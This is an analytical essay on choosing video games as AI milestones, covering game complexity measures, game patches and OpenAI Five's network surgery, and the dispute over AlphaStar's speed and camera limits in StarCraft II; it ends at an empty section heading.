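People often compare the difficulty of games by counting the ways a game could go. If a player has about b choices at each turn and a game lasts d turns, there are about b^d possible sequences of moves. Mathematicians call the full set of sequences the game tree. Berner and colleagues give figures for three games, from which the sizes of the trees follow:

| Game | Choices per turn | Turns | Possible sequences |
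|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 35 | 80 | about 10^123 |
| Go | about 250 | 150 | about 10^360 |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 | 20,000 | at least 10^78,000 |

The chess figure counts both players' moves, whereas the Dota 2 figure covers only one hero and uses the lower number of choices. Including all ten heroes would make the Dota 2 exponent about ten times as large. Even without them, it is more than 200 times the exponent for Go, but this ratio alone doesn't show that Dota 2 is incomparably harder.

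But a game with a large tree can still be easy, because difficulty depends on how hard it is to tell good moves from bad ones. Suppose two players take turns naming a whole number up to a million, until they have named a thousand numbers in all, and the higher total wins. There are 10^6,000 ways to play this game, far more than in Go, yet the right strategy is to say "a million" every time.

Most choices in Dota 2 barely differ from one another. For example, orders to walk to two adjacent spots count as separate actions. Nearly every move matters in chess and Go, but OpenAI noted that most actions in Dota 2 have only a minor effect.

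The count also depends on how the programmers describe the game. In 2018 OpenAI reported 170,000 possible actions per hero, of which about 1,000 were valid at an average moment. With 1,000 choices per turn, the tree has 10^60,000 sequences instead of 10^78,000. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame. Acting on every frame would have given a game about 80,000 turns and raised the exponent from 78,000 to more than 300,000, without changing the game or the opponents.

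StarCraft II has an even clearer example. DeepMind counted about 100 million possible actions on a screen of 84 by 84 points. Nearly all of them are ways to give one command, which selects units by dragging a box across the screen. Two corners define the box, and each can be at any of the 84 × 84 points. The new units can replace the current selection or join it, so there are 2 × 84^4, or about 99.6 million, ways to give this command. Most of these boxes select the same few units or none. Vinyals and colleagues found that a person could still play with a screen of 64 by 64 points, which would cut the number to about 34 million.

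Counts of what a program observes have the same weakness. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that its program read Dota 2 as 20,000 numbers, compared with about 70 for a chessboard. Berner and colleagues later gave about 16,000 for Dota 2 and about 1,000 for chess. The ratio between the two games fell from nearly 300 to 16 because the researchers used different encodings.

*Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar objection to state-space complexity, the number of positions a game can reach. This measure isn't always clearly defined when players can't see the whole game state, and it doesn't show whether a game is hard for computers or takes a long time to learn.

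### Hidden information, planning and teamwork

StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide part of the map from each player, unlike chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. Players therefore have to estimate how likely each of their opponents' possible plans is, decide how much effort to spend on scouting, and avoid being predictable themselves. The number of available actions doesn't measure these demands.

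Long games make it hard to learn which decisions were good. If a team loses after 45 minutes, the mistake may have come in the fifth minute. Learning programs usually handle delay by giving less weight to later rewards. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where γ is a number just below 1. The half-life, the delay at which a reward counts for half its full value, is ln 2 / (−ln γ) steps.

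OpenAI Five took 7.5 steps per second. During training, OpenAI raised the discount factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count, from 0.998 to 0.9997. This lengthened the time over which a reward's weight halves from 46 seconds to about five minutes. The longest such half-life in the paper that introduced OpenAI Five's learning algorithm was half a second. Even with γ at 0.9997, a win at the end of a 20,000-step game counts for only about 0.25% of its full value at the start.

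OpenAI gave its bots rewards before the game ended, for things such as collecting gold and killing enemy heroes. When it trained a one-on-one bot only on wins and losses, training took about ten times as long and the bot stopped improving at semi-professional strength. The difficulty of long-range planning in a game therefore depends partly on whether the game has earlier signs of who is winning. Dota 2 has many such signs, and its players already track them.

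Dota 2 also requires teamwork, which the one-on-one form of StarCraft II does not. OpenAI ran a separate copy of its network for each hero, and the copies could not send each other messages. A setting called "team spirit" determined how much each hero's reward depended on the team's average instead of the hero's own results. OpenAI raised it from 0 to 1 during training. After a test match, the commentator Blitz said the program felt like "five selfless players". Human teams have to work for that kind of unselfishness, so teamwork may have made the game harder for the people than for the program.

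### Luck and the range of skill

Luck makes a game a weaker milestone because the better player wins less often. Vinyals and colleagues describe StarCraft II as mostly deterministic, with small random variations in weapon speed and in the order in which the software updates units. Researchers can remove these variations by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the game's random number generator. A player who can't see which attack is coming can still be unlucky and prepare for the wrong one.

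Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, estimate luck from records of who beat whom. They start from a standard model in which the chance of winning depends on the difference in skill, s, and add two quantities:

P(win) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βs))

The luck parameter α is the share of games effectively decided by a coin toss. With α at 0.1, even an infinitely good player would lose 5% of games. The other quantity, β, is the "depth of competition", or the number of skill levels between a typical pair of players. A player one level above an opponent wins 73% of the time.

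For most sports and games, Jerdee and Newman found little evidence of luck in this sense. They estimated depth at 0.68 for tournament Scrabble, 1.17 for online chess and 1.77 for tournaments in the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. The better of two typical players would therefore win about 66% of the time in Scrabble, 76% in chess and 85% in *Melee*.

β describes the people playing as well as the game, which is why chess isn't deeper even though it has players at every level from beginner to grandmaster. Where organisers or software match players of similar strength, typical opponents are close in skill.

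Other measures use the whole range of skill. Cauwet and colleagues define depth as the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time, a gap of about 70 Elo points. They estimate at least 40 steps for Go, 16 for chess, 10 for League of Legends, 4 for backgammon and 1 for poker. *Ludometrics* (2018), which discusses the same idea as a way to measure luck, suggests 10 to 15 for chess and 2 or 3 for the dice game Yahtzee.

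The length of these chains depends on who is in the population. Jerdee and Newman object that the distance between the best and worst players tends to grow as more people join, even if the game stays the same. Cauwet and colleagues point out that "who was born first" would be an extremely deep game by their definition, because the older person always wins. They also note that backgammon and poker have not been very easy for computers, despite their short chains.

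A long chain of skill levels is useful in a milestone mainly because it makes progress visible. A Go program can pass dozens of distinct levels of player before it reaches the champion. In a game with two or three levels, observers see little progress before a program reaches the milestone, and the "best player" may just be whoever has been luckiest lately.

### Six games compared

The table below adds chess, Go, League of Legends and Angry Birds to the two games that the laboratories chose. Angry Birds is on the 2016 list, where the task is to play new levels better than the best human players. It is a single-player puzzle game in which the player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. There is no opponent to adapt to the program and no time limit on aiming, and the hard part is predicting how the blocks will fall.

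Player numbers are difficult to compare because publishers count different things, and chess and Go have no publisher to count players. Riot later reported 180 million monthly players, but PC Gamer's *With 180 million players, League of Legends games have more active users* explains that this covered five related games, including one for mobile phones. LoLNow's *LoL Player Count 2026* unofficially estimates 120 to 135 million for League of Legends itself, because Riot no longer publishes a running total. The same site estimates that 1 to 1.2 million people are typically online at once. Dota 2 averaged between 500,000 and a million players online at once from 2013 to 2019, so League's lead looks much smaller on this measure than in monthly players.

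| Game | Players | Access for programs | Updates | Hidden information | Reliance on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No central count; over 124,000 in German federation records alone | Easy to program; free software on any system | Rules almost never change | None | Low, except in games with very short time limits |
| Go | No central count | Easy to program; free software on any system | Rules almost never change | None | Low, except in games with very short time limits |
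| StarCraft II | No official current count; about 20 million public replays by 2023 | Official API since 2017, including a Linux version | Occasional balance patches and changes of maps | Yes: fog of war | Very high |
| Dota 2 | About 13 million a month (2016) | Official bot API since December 2016; runs on Linux | About every two weeks (2018) | Yes: fog of war | High |
| League of Legends | 120 to 135 million a month (2026, unofficial) | No Linux version or game API when OpenAI looked in 2016 | About every two weeks | Yes: fog of war | High |
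| Angry Birds | Very many casual players, but no ranked opponents | Programs can work from screenshots | Mostly new levels | None on the screen, but the physics has to be learned | Low |

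## Testing on a game that keeps being updated

Chess stays the same from year to year, but the publishers of StarCraft II, Dota 2 and League of Legends keep changing their games, so a milestone set in one of them needs a rule about which version counts.

### What a patch changes

Many patches mainly fix bugs and adjust a few numbers, but some change how everyone has to play. Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes*, from mid-2026, describe one that does. Each player now starts with 8 workers instead of 12. Large mineral patches hold 1,600 units instead of 1,800, and small ones hold 1,100 instead of 900. Psionic Storm, a Protoss spell that hurts everything in an area, does 100 points of damage instead of 110. The update also comes with a new set of maps.

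The change in workers matters most, because it cuts income at the start of the game by a third. Professionals memorise their openings almost to the second. They know when to add each building, when an enemy's earliest attack could arrive and when a scout has to be in place to see it coming. All of these times change when the starting income changes. Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 PTR Patch Notes*, written for the public test version (PTR), state that the aim is a longer early and middle game.

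Small changes to numbers can matter too. If an update lowers the damage of a full Psionic Storm from 110 to 100, a unit with 105 health survives it instead of dying. A player who has learned to move that unit out of every storm then has to learn when to leave it there.

When a game is updated, a professional player's quick hands and ability to divide attention carry over, but much of what the player knows about timings and match-ups does not. A program trained by self-play has the same problem, and OpenAI Five, unlike a human player, could not read the patch notes to learn what had changed.

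### How often the three games change

Mobalytics' *2026 LoL Patch Schedule* (2026) lists 24 League of Legends patches for the year, about one every two weeks from 8 January to 9 December. Riot's *Patch 26.2 Notes* (Cabreros and House, 2026) give 22 January as the date for the second patch's new content, two weeks after the first patch.

Valve's updates are harder to plan around. *Dota 2 Patch Schedule* (2026) finds no reliable pattern in the gaps between them. Dota2ProTracker counts 117 patches since version 7.08, which came out in early 2018, and classes 34 of them as major. Patches have averaged roughly one every four weeks, but they often come in clusters. Version 7.41 came out on 24 March 2026, according to Console & PC Gaming's *Dota 2 7.41 introduces vision tools, neutral-crafting fixes, and deprecates older GPUs* (2026). It removed Facets, a system that let players choose between variants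 of each hero, added items and abilities, and changed the map. PCGamesN's *A huge new Dota 2 patch U-turns* (2026) reports that it arrived as the group stage of a major tournament, ESL One Birmingham, was ending.

Version 7.41a followed four days later, during the same tournament, and changed more than 30 heroes (Таран, 2026, *Dota 2 Receives Balance Patch 7.41a*). With two days of play left, rdy.gg (2026) thought it could disrupt the event even more than the first patch had. On 7 April, Valve changed more than 60 heroes in 7.41b (Таран, 2026, *Dota 2 receives patch 7.41b*).

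StarCraft II gets the fewest patches of the three. Blizzard stopped making new content for it in 2020, and The FPS Review's *StarCraft 2’s Biggest Balance Patch in 11 Years Just Hit the PTR* describes most patches since then as quiet and incremental. Version 5.0.16, which reached the test server on 29 May 2026, was the exception. After about a week of live play, Blizzard cut the gas in each geyser from 2,500 units to 2,000, according to its *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Hotfix Patch Notes*. Kicevski (2026) reports in *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed* that by 1 October Blizzard was testing version 5.0.17, which returns most of the game's balance to its state in 5.0.15. A program trained on 5.0.16 that summer would have been prepared for a version of the game that lasted a few months.

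Updates can change the same number repeatedly. According to Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.15 Patch Notes*, that version raised Psionic Storm's total damage from 80 to 140, spread over twice as long. A hotfix then lowered the damage to 110, according to the *StarCraft II 5.0.15 Hotfix Patch Notes*, and version 5.0.16 lowered it again to 100.

### What the updates demanded of OpenAI

Steam's two-week limit on offline play meant OpenAI could not put off the patches for long. OpenAI Five began training on 30 June 2018. According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI moved it to version 7.19 of Dota 2 in August and to 7.20 in December, which brought new items, an extra item slot and a changed map. On 5 April 2019, eight days before the match with the world champions, OpenAI moved it to 7.21d. OpenAI later found that training a new network to the same standard takes about two months, too long to start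 again before the match. The team instead altered its existing network, using a set of methods it called surgery.

### How surgery works

A neural network uses a large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn a description of the game into a choice of action. The weights are stored in tables whose sizes depend on the number of inputs and actions. A new item in Dota 2 needs new inputs and a new action, so the old tables no longer fit.

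The obvious repair does a lot of damage to a skilled network. It involves enlarging the tables and filling the new entries with random numbers, which is how training normally begins. The random numbers disturb the rest of the network, so it plays badly, and the large corrections that follow wipe out what it had learned.

OpenAI therefore kept the old weights and chose the new ones so that the altered network would act exactly as the old one did. In the simplest case, where only the inside of the network changes, the condition is

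π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

Here o is what the network receives at one moment, π is the old network, which gives a probability for each action, and π̂ is the new one. If the patch adds inputs, the two networks no longer receive the same observation. The condition then has to refer to the state of the game itself, s:

π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every state s

E is the program that turns the state of the game into the old list of numbers, and Ê produces the new, longer list.

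Suppose one unit of the network combines two inputs, a hero's health (0.5) and gold (0.2), with weights of 2 and −1. Its output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. When OpenAI moved to version 7.20, it added the number of empty item slots as an input. If three slots are empty and the new input has a weight of zero, the output is 0.8 + 0 × 3 = 0.8. The output is the same for any number of empty slots, so the rest of the network receives the same value as before and the hero acts the same way.

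Training moves the new weight away from zero. It changes a weight in proportion to its input, which is 3 here, and to how much a different output would have helped, and neither depends on the weight's current value. If a higher output would have led to better play, the weight might rise to 0.1 and the output to 1.1, and the network would begin to use the new information.

When OpenAI added units inside the network, it gave them random incoming weights, so that each would compute something different, and outgoing weights of zero, so that they wouldn't affect the next layer at first. This method didn't work for the network's memory, which OpenAI doubled in size in August 2018. A memory unit feeds back into the memory, so random weights would affect play immediately, while zeros would leave all the new units permanently identical. OpenAI instead used small random weights, as large as it could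 make them without noticeably lowering the program's TrueSkill rating.

Training then restarted cautiously:

1. OpenAI made the same alterations to the stored older versions that served as practice opponents. A botched conversion would have left those opponents permanently weaker.
2. For several hours the network played without learning, while the training software's running averages adjusted to its new shape.
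3. Where possible, the team phased in the new feature, from none of the practice games to all of them. If the rating fell, it went back and tried more slowly.

The team learned the value of the third step from "buyback", which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. A fixed script had been deciding when to buy back. When OpenAI gave that decision to the network all at once, the network used buyback badly, then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which both sides used it badly.

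The condition preserves behaviour, but not necessarily strength. If a patch weakens an attack the network often uses, a network that acts as before will keep using it, and only more training can correct that. Berner and colleagues found it fairly easy to move to new versions of Dota 2. They could often just switch the practice games to the new version, because the old network played it well enough to adapt. Removing inputs was harder, since that usually breaks the condition, so OpenAI left obsolete inputs in place and fixed them at constant values.

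### Rerun and the cost of carrying on

OpenAI carried out more than twenty surgeries in ten months, and many other attempts failed. Retraining from scratch for two months after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months. Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive, because a team that had to start again each time would have made fewer changes.

The 40 months are also a poor measure of how much retraining Valve's patches would have required. The log of successful surgeries and major changes has fifteen dated entries after the start of training, some of which combine several changes, and only three are new versions of Dota 2. OpenAI chose to make most of the others, such as enlarging the network and adding inputs. At two months per restart, restarting for each of the three versions would have taken six months. The timing was the bigger problem, because one of those restarts would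 have had to fit into eight days.

After the match, OpenAI trained a second network, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, using the final network design. Training took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with about 770 for OpenAI Five. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day.) Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, a lead of roughly 680 Elo points, and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

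The four-fifths difference in computing can't all be attributed to surgery, because Rerun benefited from ten months of lessons about settings and design that OpenAI could not have had at the start. Both figures cover only the part of training that updates the network, about 30% of the cost of the run. Berner and colleagues also warn that the total for OpenAI Five deserves "a large grain of salt", because it leaves out the computing the team used before it last restarted training from scratch.

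The difference in strength is more troubling. OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill level than Rerun reached, and the team left how to avoid this to future work. A system that has followed the live game for months may therefore be weaker than one its developer could build in two months without changes. A defeat would then be weaker evidence about what AI can do than it appears to be.

### Choosing a version for the milestone

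The author of a milestone can fix one version permanently, require whatever version is live on the day of the match, or have the organisers name a version in advance.

| Rule | Fairness | Cost to the developer | Repeating the test later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one version for good | Favours the program once professionals have moved on to newer versions | Lowest, because one training run is enough | Possible for as long as that version still runs |
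| Use the live version on match day | Suits professionals, unless a patch has only just come out | Highest, because a patch can arrive at any time | Possible only if somebody keeps a copy |
| Name a version beforehand | Depends on how much notice there is | In between; two months' notice would have been enough to train Rerun | Also needs a copy, but everyone knows in advance what to keep |

In a Dota 2 match on 8 April 2026 under the live rule, both sides would have played version 7.41b, which was one day old and had changed more than 60 heroes. The professionals could at least have read the patch notes and discussed them. If the organisers had instead named the version that was current 30 days before the match, both sides would have played a version from before 7.41, which still had Facets and which the professionals had stopped playing two weeks earlier. With seven days' notice, they would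 have played 7.41a, by then eleven days old.

A short notice period like this seems the best choice for Dota 2. The milestone could require the version that is live seven days before the match. If Valve releases another patch in that week and the organisers can't run the older version, they would postpone the match until both sides have had seven days with the new one. Online games normally update themselves, so the organisers may be unable to keep the older version without the publisher's help.

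Scheduling is simpler for League of Legends because organisers can look up the date of the next patch and hold the match the day before, when everyone has had nearly two weeks with the current version. For StarCraft II, they should avoid the first weeks after a large patch, when Blizzard is likely to make corrections.

Permanently fixing the game version is useful for comparing programs with each other over several years. It works badly for a match against people, because the professionals would have to relearn an old version for one event, while the program would have practised nothing else.

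Whichever rule applies, the organisers should record the list of maps and the full version number, including the letter, because "Dota 2, spring 2026" could refer to at least four versions of the game.

### After the version has gone

If a milestone was for a program to beat the Dota 2 world champions by the end of 2019, later patches, even ones that redesign the map, don't change whether it was met.

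A claim in the present tense, such as "AI can beat the best Dota 2 players", is about today's champions on today's version, and the win by itself is no evidence for it. OpenAI turned off its program on 22 April 2019, nine days after the match. The program has never played the versions with later heroes and items, and its network has no inputs for them.

The 2016 list's test of feasibility, whether a leading lab could do the task within a year, falls between these two. The history of the training run is better evidence for this than the match is. OpenAI's program stayed strong through three new versions of the game, and Rerun reached the same standard in two months. A lab with OpenAI's resources could therefore very probably have repeated the result on the next version, at least with the same limited set of heroes. The argument weakens as changes accumulate, and by version 7.41 it rests mostly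 on the belief that the same kind of training would still work.

With a saved copy of version 7.21d of Dota 2 and the stored network, a researcher could test OpenAI Five against a newer program. But nobody could reassemble a team that plays 7.21d as well as the champions of April 2019 did, because those players have spent years learning other versions. Comparisons between programs can also mislead. Berner and colleagues rated all their earlier networks on the final version of the game, and note that this made the early ones look weaker than they were, because they had trained under different rules.

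## Setting the terms between machine and human players

After choosing a version of the game, the organisers must decide how the machine may play it. A program can play through an API, without the screen, mouse and keyboard that people need. StarCraft's designers assumed that players would be limited by human reactions and hands, and Vinyals and colleagues argue in their 2019 *Nature* paper on AlphaStar that removing those limits makes it a different game.

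The terms of a match have to settle at least these points:

- whether the program works from a picture of the screen or from a list of units and their properties
- whether it has to move the game's camera to see and act in different places
- how soon it may react to something new
- how many commands it may give, over what period, and how accurately it may aim them
- which characters, items, maps or decisions the organisers take out of the game

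### AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa

On 12 December 2018, AlphaStar won all five games it played against the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch. TLO specialises in the Zerg but played as the Protoss, the only race DeepMind had trained AlphaStar to play. DeepMind rated him a top professional with the Zerg and Grandmaster level with the Protoss.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar for another week and then invited a stronger opponent, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, whom it estimated to be among the ten best Protoss players in the world. On 19 December AlphaStar also beat MaNa 5–0. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019, when it announced them in a live broadcast. During the broadcast MaNa played one more game, against a new version of AlphaStar, and won.

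In the ten secret games, AlphaStar received a list of every unit not hidden by the fog of war, with its position, health and other properties. It could follow them all at once without moving a camera. The version that lost in January had a camera, so it got about one screen's worth of information at a time and had to use commands to look elsewhere, though it still read data instead of pixels.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost as soon as DeepMind switched off one of its superhuman advantages. But this was a single game, and the camera was not the only difference. DeepMind had trained the new version for just seven days, which Korzekwa estimates was half the training of the agents that had beaten MaNa. The agents that played TLO had also received about half as much training, and they lost 94% of their training games against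 the agents that later beat MaNa. MaNa had also found a way to harass AlphaStar's base that it handled very badly, and the December versions may have had the same weakness.

Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most. The new version seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, as one would expect of a program that can no longer see everything.

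In a cleaner comparison, DeepMind trained two new agents in the same way for seven days, one with the camera and one without. The camera agent ended up almost as strong, with a rating above 7,000 on the company's internal leaderboard. This suggests that the camera weakens a program only slightly once the program has learned to use it. However, the ratings can't reflect a weakness that no program on the leaderboard can exploit, and MaNa won by exploiting such a weakness.

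AlphaStar was a collection of agents that DeepMind had trained to favour different strategies, and the two professionals, TLO and MaNa, faced 11 different agents in 11 games. Normally a player who loses the first game of a match can use what it revealed about the opponent, but TLO and MaNa had a new opponent in every game. A milestone that refers to "an AI system" should therefore specify whether the developer may switch agents between games.

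DeepMind also stated in its announcement that the matches took place "without any game restrictions". It hadn't removed any units or rules, but every game was Protoss against Protoss, on one map. Professionals in a normal tournament have to prepare for three races and several maps.

### The dispute about speed

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute in these matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It also reported an average delay of 350 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action, which is slow for a person. DeepMind concluded from these figures and the camera test that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking, faster reactions or its view of the map.

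Many StarCraft players who watched the recordings disagreed. Five days later DeepMind added a clarification to its graph of the speeds. TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, which repeat a command while the player holds the key down. AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Korzekwa went through the recordings to find out what the players were doing when they were fastest. In AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, the human player looks faster on both average and peak speed. MaNa averaged 270 actions per minute and AlphaStar 180. Over the busiest five seconds, MaNa reached a rate of 615 and AlphaStar 495.

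But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when little was happening. He was switching between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar's peak came near the end, in the battle that probably decided the game. Its commands moved units around obstacles while keeping them together, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemies, and lifted others off the ground to disable them. Nearly all of these commands needed exact timing.

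To find out how fast people are in battle, Korzekwa took 15 recordings of tournament games involving players known for their speed, and noted the peaks inside and outside combat:

| | Highest rates over five seconds, in actions per minute |
|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat | Often 550 to 600 |
| Professionals in combat | Mostly 200 to 350, with a few much higher |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 |
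| Lowest peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | Just under 500 |

The few very high human figures in combat are doubtful because they tended to come from moments when a player was also ordering new units at home or clicking the same spot repeatedly. For example, Serral, then one of the best players in the world, reached 600 actions per minute for ten seconds, but about a third of those 100 actions came from holding down a key to turn a group of larvae into soldiers. Leaving such cases out, Korzekwa could not confidently say that any professional had exceeded 400 to 450 actions per minute in combat. AlphaStar exceeded 400 for five seconds of fighting on 14 occasions, and 500 on six, with no wasted or misplaced clicks.

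Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to affect the match substantially, and was probably why it won. The measurements have some weaknesses. The list of fast players came from StarCraft fans on Reddit, so it may have missed somebody faster. Korzekwa is not an expert player and had to judge by eye whether each peak was in combat. The software that counted the actions was sometimes off by a few seconds, which matters when the periods are only five seconds long. Still, these errors would have to be large to close a gap between 350 and 500.

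It is harder to show that AlphaStar would have lost without the extra speed, because nobody repeated the December match with a lower limit. MaNa said afterwards that the games had revealed "how much my gameplay relies on forcing mistakes". A professional can't use that skill to force misclicks from an opponent that never makes them, whatever its strategy. DeepMind's explanation also rests on the averages, which are the wrong figures for this question.

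### Why a cap on the average fails

A cap on a program's average speed limits its total actions in a game, but not when it takes them. At 180 actions per minute, a ten-minute game allows 1,800 actions. A program that averages 140 a minute for the first nine minutes can take 540 in the tenth. It can then fight for that whole minute at a speed that professionals don't seem to reach in combat even for five seconds, and its average for the game will still be well below MaNa's.

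People can't save up actions like this. A professional who sits still for nine minutes doesn't get faster fingers in the tenth.

The human averages are also inflated, so a cap set at "the human average" is too generous. Korzekwa tested this by playing two games against StarCraft II's built-in opponent, adding as many pointless clicks and key presses as possible in one of them. The speeds were 130 actions per minute with the padding and 50 without, and the games went about equally well. With the right settings, holding down a key can repeat a command more than 6,000 times a minute. A program allowed to match TLO's 678 actions per minute could therefore issue hundreds of useful commands a minute where TLO was only repeating commands.

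A better cap covers a short period and doesn't count repeated commands. According to Packt's *DeepMind AI's AlphaStar achieves Grandmaster level in StarCraft II*, DeepMind later allowed AlphaStar 22 non-duplicated actions every five seconds. That is 264 a minute, in the middle of the range Korzekwa found for professionals in combat.

A cap of 22 actions in any five seconds still allows short bursts if it is the only limit. A program that uses all 22 in one second is acting at a rate of 1,320 a minute, and a second can be long enough to save several units. The terms therefore need a cap for each second as well as for every five seconds. DeepMind told players in the summer of 2019 that it was limiting both actions per minute and actions per second.

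Where to set the speed limit is a matter of judgement. One principled choice is the lowest peak speed in combat at which a professional has won, which was 215 in Korzekwa's sample. Nobody could then attribute a victory to speed, since a person has won at the highest level without going any faster. Some StarCraft players wanted DeepMind to win at a speed below any professional's. That would demonstrate strategy well, but it is a different milestone from matching the best players, who are allowed to be fast.

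None of these caps limits accuracy. AlphaStar specified a unit and the coordinates of its target, so it could not press the wrong key or click beside a moving soldier. Organisers could add a random error about as large as a professional's to each click, or make the program wait longer after a click on the far side of the screen. DeepMind mentions neither measure in its descriptions of AlphaStar.

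### What DeepMind changed

In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European ladder against players who had opted in. DeepMind (2019) reported the results that October and wrote that AlphaStar now played under human-like constraints, with a camera and stronger limits on how often it could act. AlphaStar could also play all three races, and the ladder assigned the maps.

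In the system Vinyals and colleagues describe, every command passes through a monitoring layer that limits the rate. AlphaStar's peak action rate was now well below that of human players, and computation and network latency delayed its reactions. In the replays Korzekwa looked at, the highest peaks were about 380 actions per minute, outside combat. This is above the limit of 264, possibly because Korzekwa's count included repeated commands.

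AlphaStar could now only target enemy units inside the camera's view, and its data left out some properties of enemy units outside that view. Unlike a human player, it still received a list of units, including enemies beyond the edge of its screen if one of its own units could see them. It could also give an order to any selection of its own units in a single action, whereas a person has to drag a box around the units, or assign them to a "control group" beforehand and press its hotkey.

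Opponents noticed this last difference. The Dutch commentator Lowko beat an odd player on the ladder, watched the replay, and saw that the other side had used no control groups, though hardly anyone at that level plays without them. Until then, neither Lowko nor most other opponents seem to have realised they were playing a program. Korzekwa suggests that the blind test gave DeepMind a reason to keep the speed realistic, since superhuman control would have revealed that AlphaStar was a program. Anonymity is therefore a useful check on the terms, although a program can be unfairly accurate without anybody noticing.

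TLO, one of the paper's co-authors, helped set the new limits, and a professional player approved the conditions in a statement published with the paper. A professional is the right sort of person to ask, but if people will argue about the milestone, that professional should have no part in the project.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested how the speed limits affected AlphaStar's strength. In a simplified setting, with one map, Protoss against Protoss and a short training run, they trained versions with different limits and rated them against a fixed set of other programs. Versions with much lower limits were much weaker but, to the team's surprise, versions with higher limits were weaker too. They tentatively suggest that a faster program focuses on perfecting small fights and learns fewer strategies.

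This result shows that a human-like speed limit need not stop a developer from building a strong player. Under the new limits, AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of the ladder's rated players. The result doesn't settle the argument about December 2018, because the test opponents were programs. Programs don't tire or misclick, so superhuman control might give less of an advantage against them than it did against MaNa.

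The camera was a slightly larger handicap at the start of training. Agents that had only learned to imitate human games beat the built-in "Elite" opponent 87% of the time with the camera and 96% without it.

### What OpenAI left out of Dota 2

DeepMind kept nearly all of StarCraft II and argued about the controls. OpenAI removed parts of Dota 2, which is a larger game. It limited the pool to 17 of the 117 heroes. It also removed the Illusion Rune and three items (Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon) because they let a player temporarily control several units, and supporting that would have complicated the program.

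The restrictions changed from event to event, as the list of matches in Berner and colleagues shows:

| Event | How the sides got their heroes | Couriers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal matches, June 2018 | Both sides played the same heroes, and the rules excluded invisibility | Several per team |
| Match against a team of commentators, August 2018 | The sides drafted; in the third game the audience chose | Several per team |
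| The International, August 2018 | Line-ups fixed beforehand | Normal |
| Match against OG, April 2019 | The sides drafted from the 17 heroes | Normal |

Under the normal rules of the time each team had one courier, so having several was a substantial change.

These cuts affected the two sides differently. OpenAI Five had played only the reduced game, while OG's players had spent years on the full one, and much of what they knew concerned heroes and items they couldn't use.

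The draft in the first game against OG gives some idea of how much this disadvantaged them. OpenAI had used OpenAI Five to estimate in advance the chance of winning for every possible pair of line-ups. At each turn, a drafting program picked the hero that gave the best estimated chance if the opponents replied as well as they could. OpenAI Five began with an estimated 52.8% chance of winning. After OG's first pick the estimate rose to 65.1%, and OG's next two picks raised it further. The estimates describe games between copies of OpenAI Five, which plays some heroes quite differently from people, so OG's picks may have been better than they look. Still, OG had to rely on experience with a different game, against a program that had an estimate for every line-up in the reduced one.

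People at OpenAI also wrote some of the program's decisions by hand. Simple scripts decided:

- which items each hero bought, in a fixed order
- which of a hero's abilities to improve at each level
- which items to carry ready for use and which to keep in reserve
- where the courier went

The scripts that bought items for OpenAI Five could have hurt it as easily as helped it, because a team that always buys the same items is predictable. It doesn't matter that people wrote part of the program if the milestone is to beat the best players, but the scripts count as human help if the milestone is to learn the game from self-play. So does the randomisation OpenAI used to prepare the program for other people's purchases, because it drew on the items people usually buy in real games.

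### What OpenAI Five saw and how fast it reacted

OpenAI Five read the game as arrays of numbers, which left out a few small things that a human player can find out. OpenAI took care not to include anything that a human player couldn't learn, and Valve's interface withheld whatever the fog of war hid. For a few quantities that players can only estimate, such as the time since a unit last attacked, OpenAI wrote scripts that estimated them from what was visible.

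The program still had one large advantage, because it received all of this information at every step. A person has to click to check an enemy hero's items or look at a distant fight, and can't watch anything else in the meantime.

Berner and colleagues consider reaction time the main measure of dexterity in Dota 2, because each player controls so few units. OpenAI Five's reaction time resulted from how OpenAI connected it to the game. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second. The program received an observation every four frames, and a surprising event could occur on any of those four. The game ran for another four frames while the network computed its response, so the response came five to eight frames after the event. That is 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217 milliseconds (6.5 frames).

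In controlled experiments, a typical person takes about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. OpenAI found no reliable figures for Dota 2 professionals, but thought that people were probably slower during a real game. On average, the program reacted about one frame faster than a typical person in a controlled experiment.

That comparison understates the program's advantage. OpenAI Five reacted equally quickly to events anywhere it could see. A human player looking at one part of the map may take a second or more to notice an attack in another, and the quarter of a second begins only after that. AlphaStar's 350 milliseconds in December 2018 had the same flaw. A limit on reaction time is comparable to a human one only if the program also has to look in the right place.

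### OpenAI's defence and the hero-pool experiment

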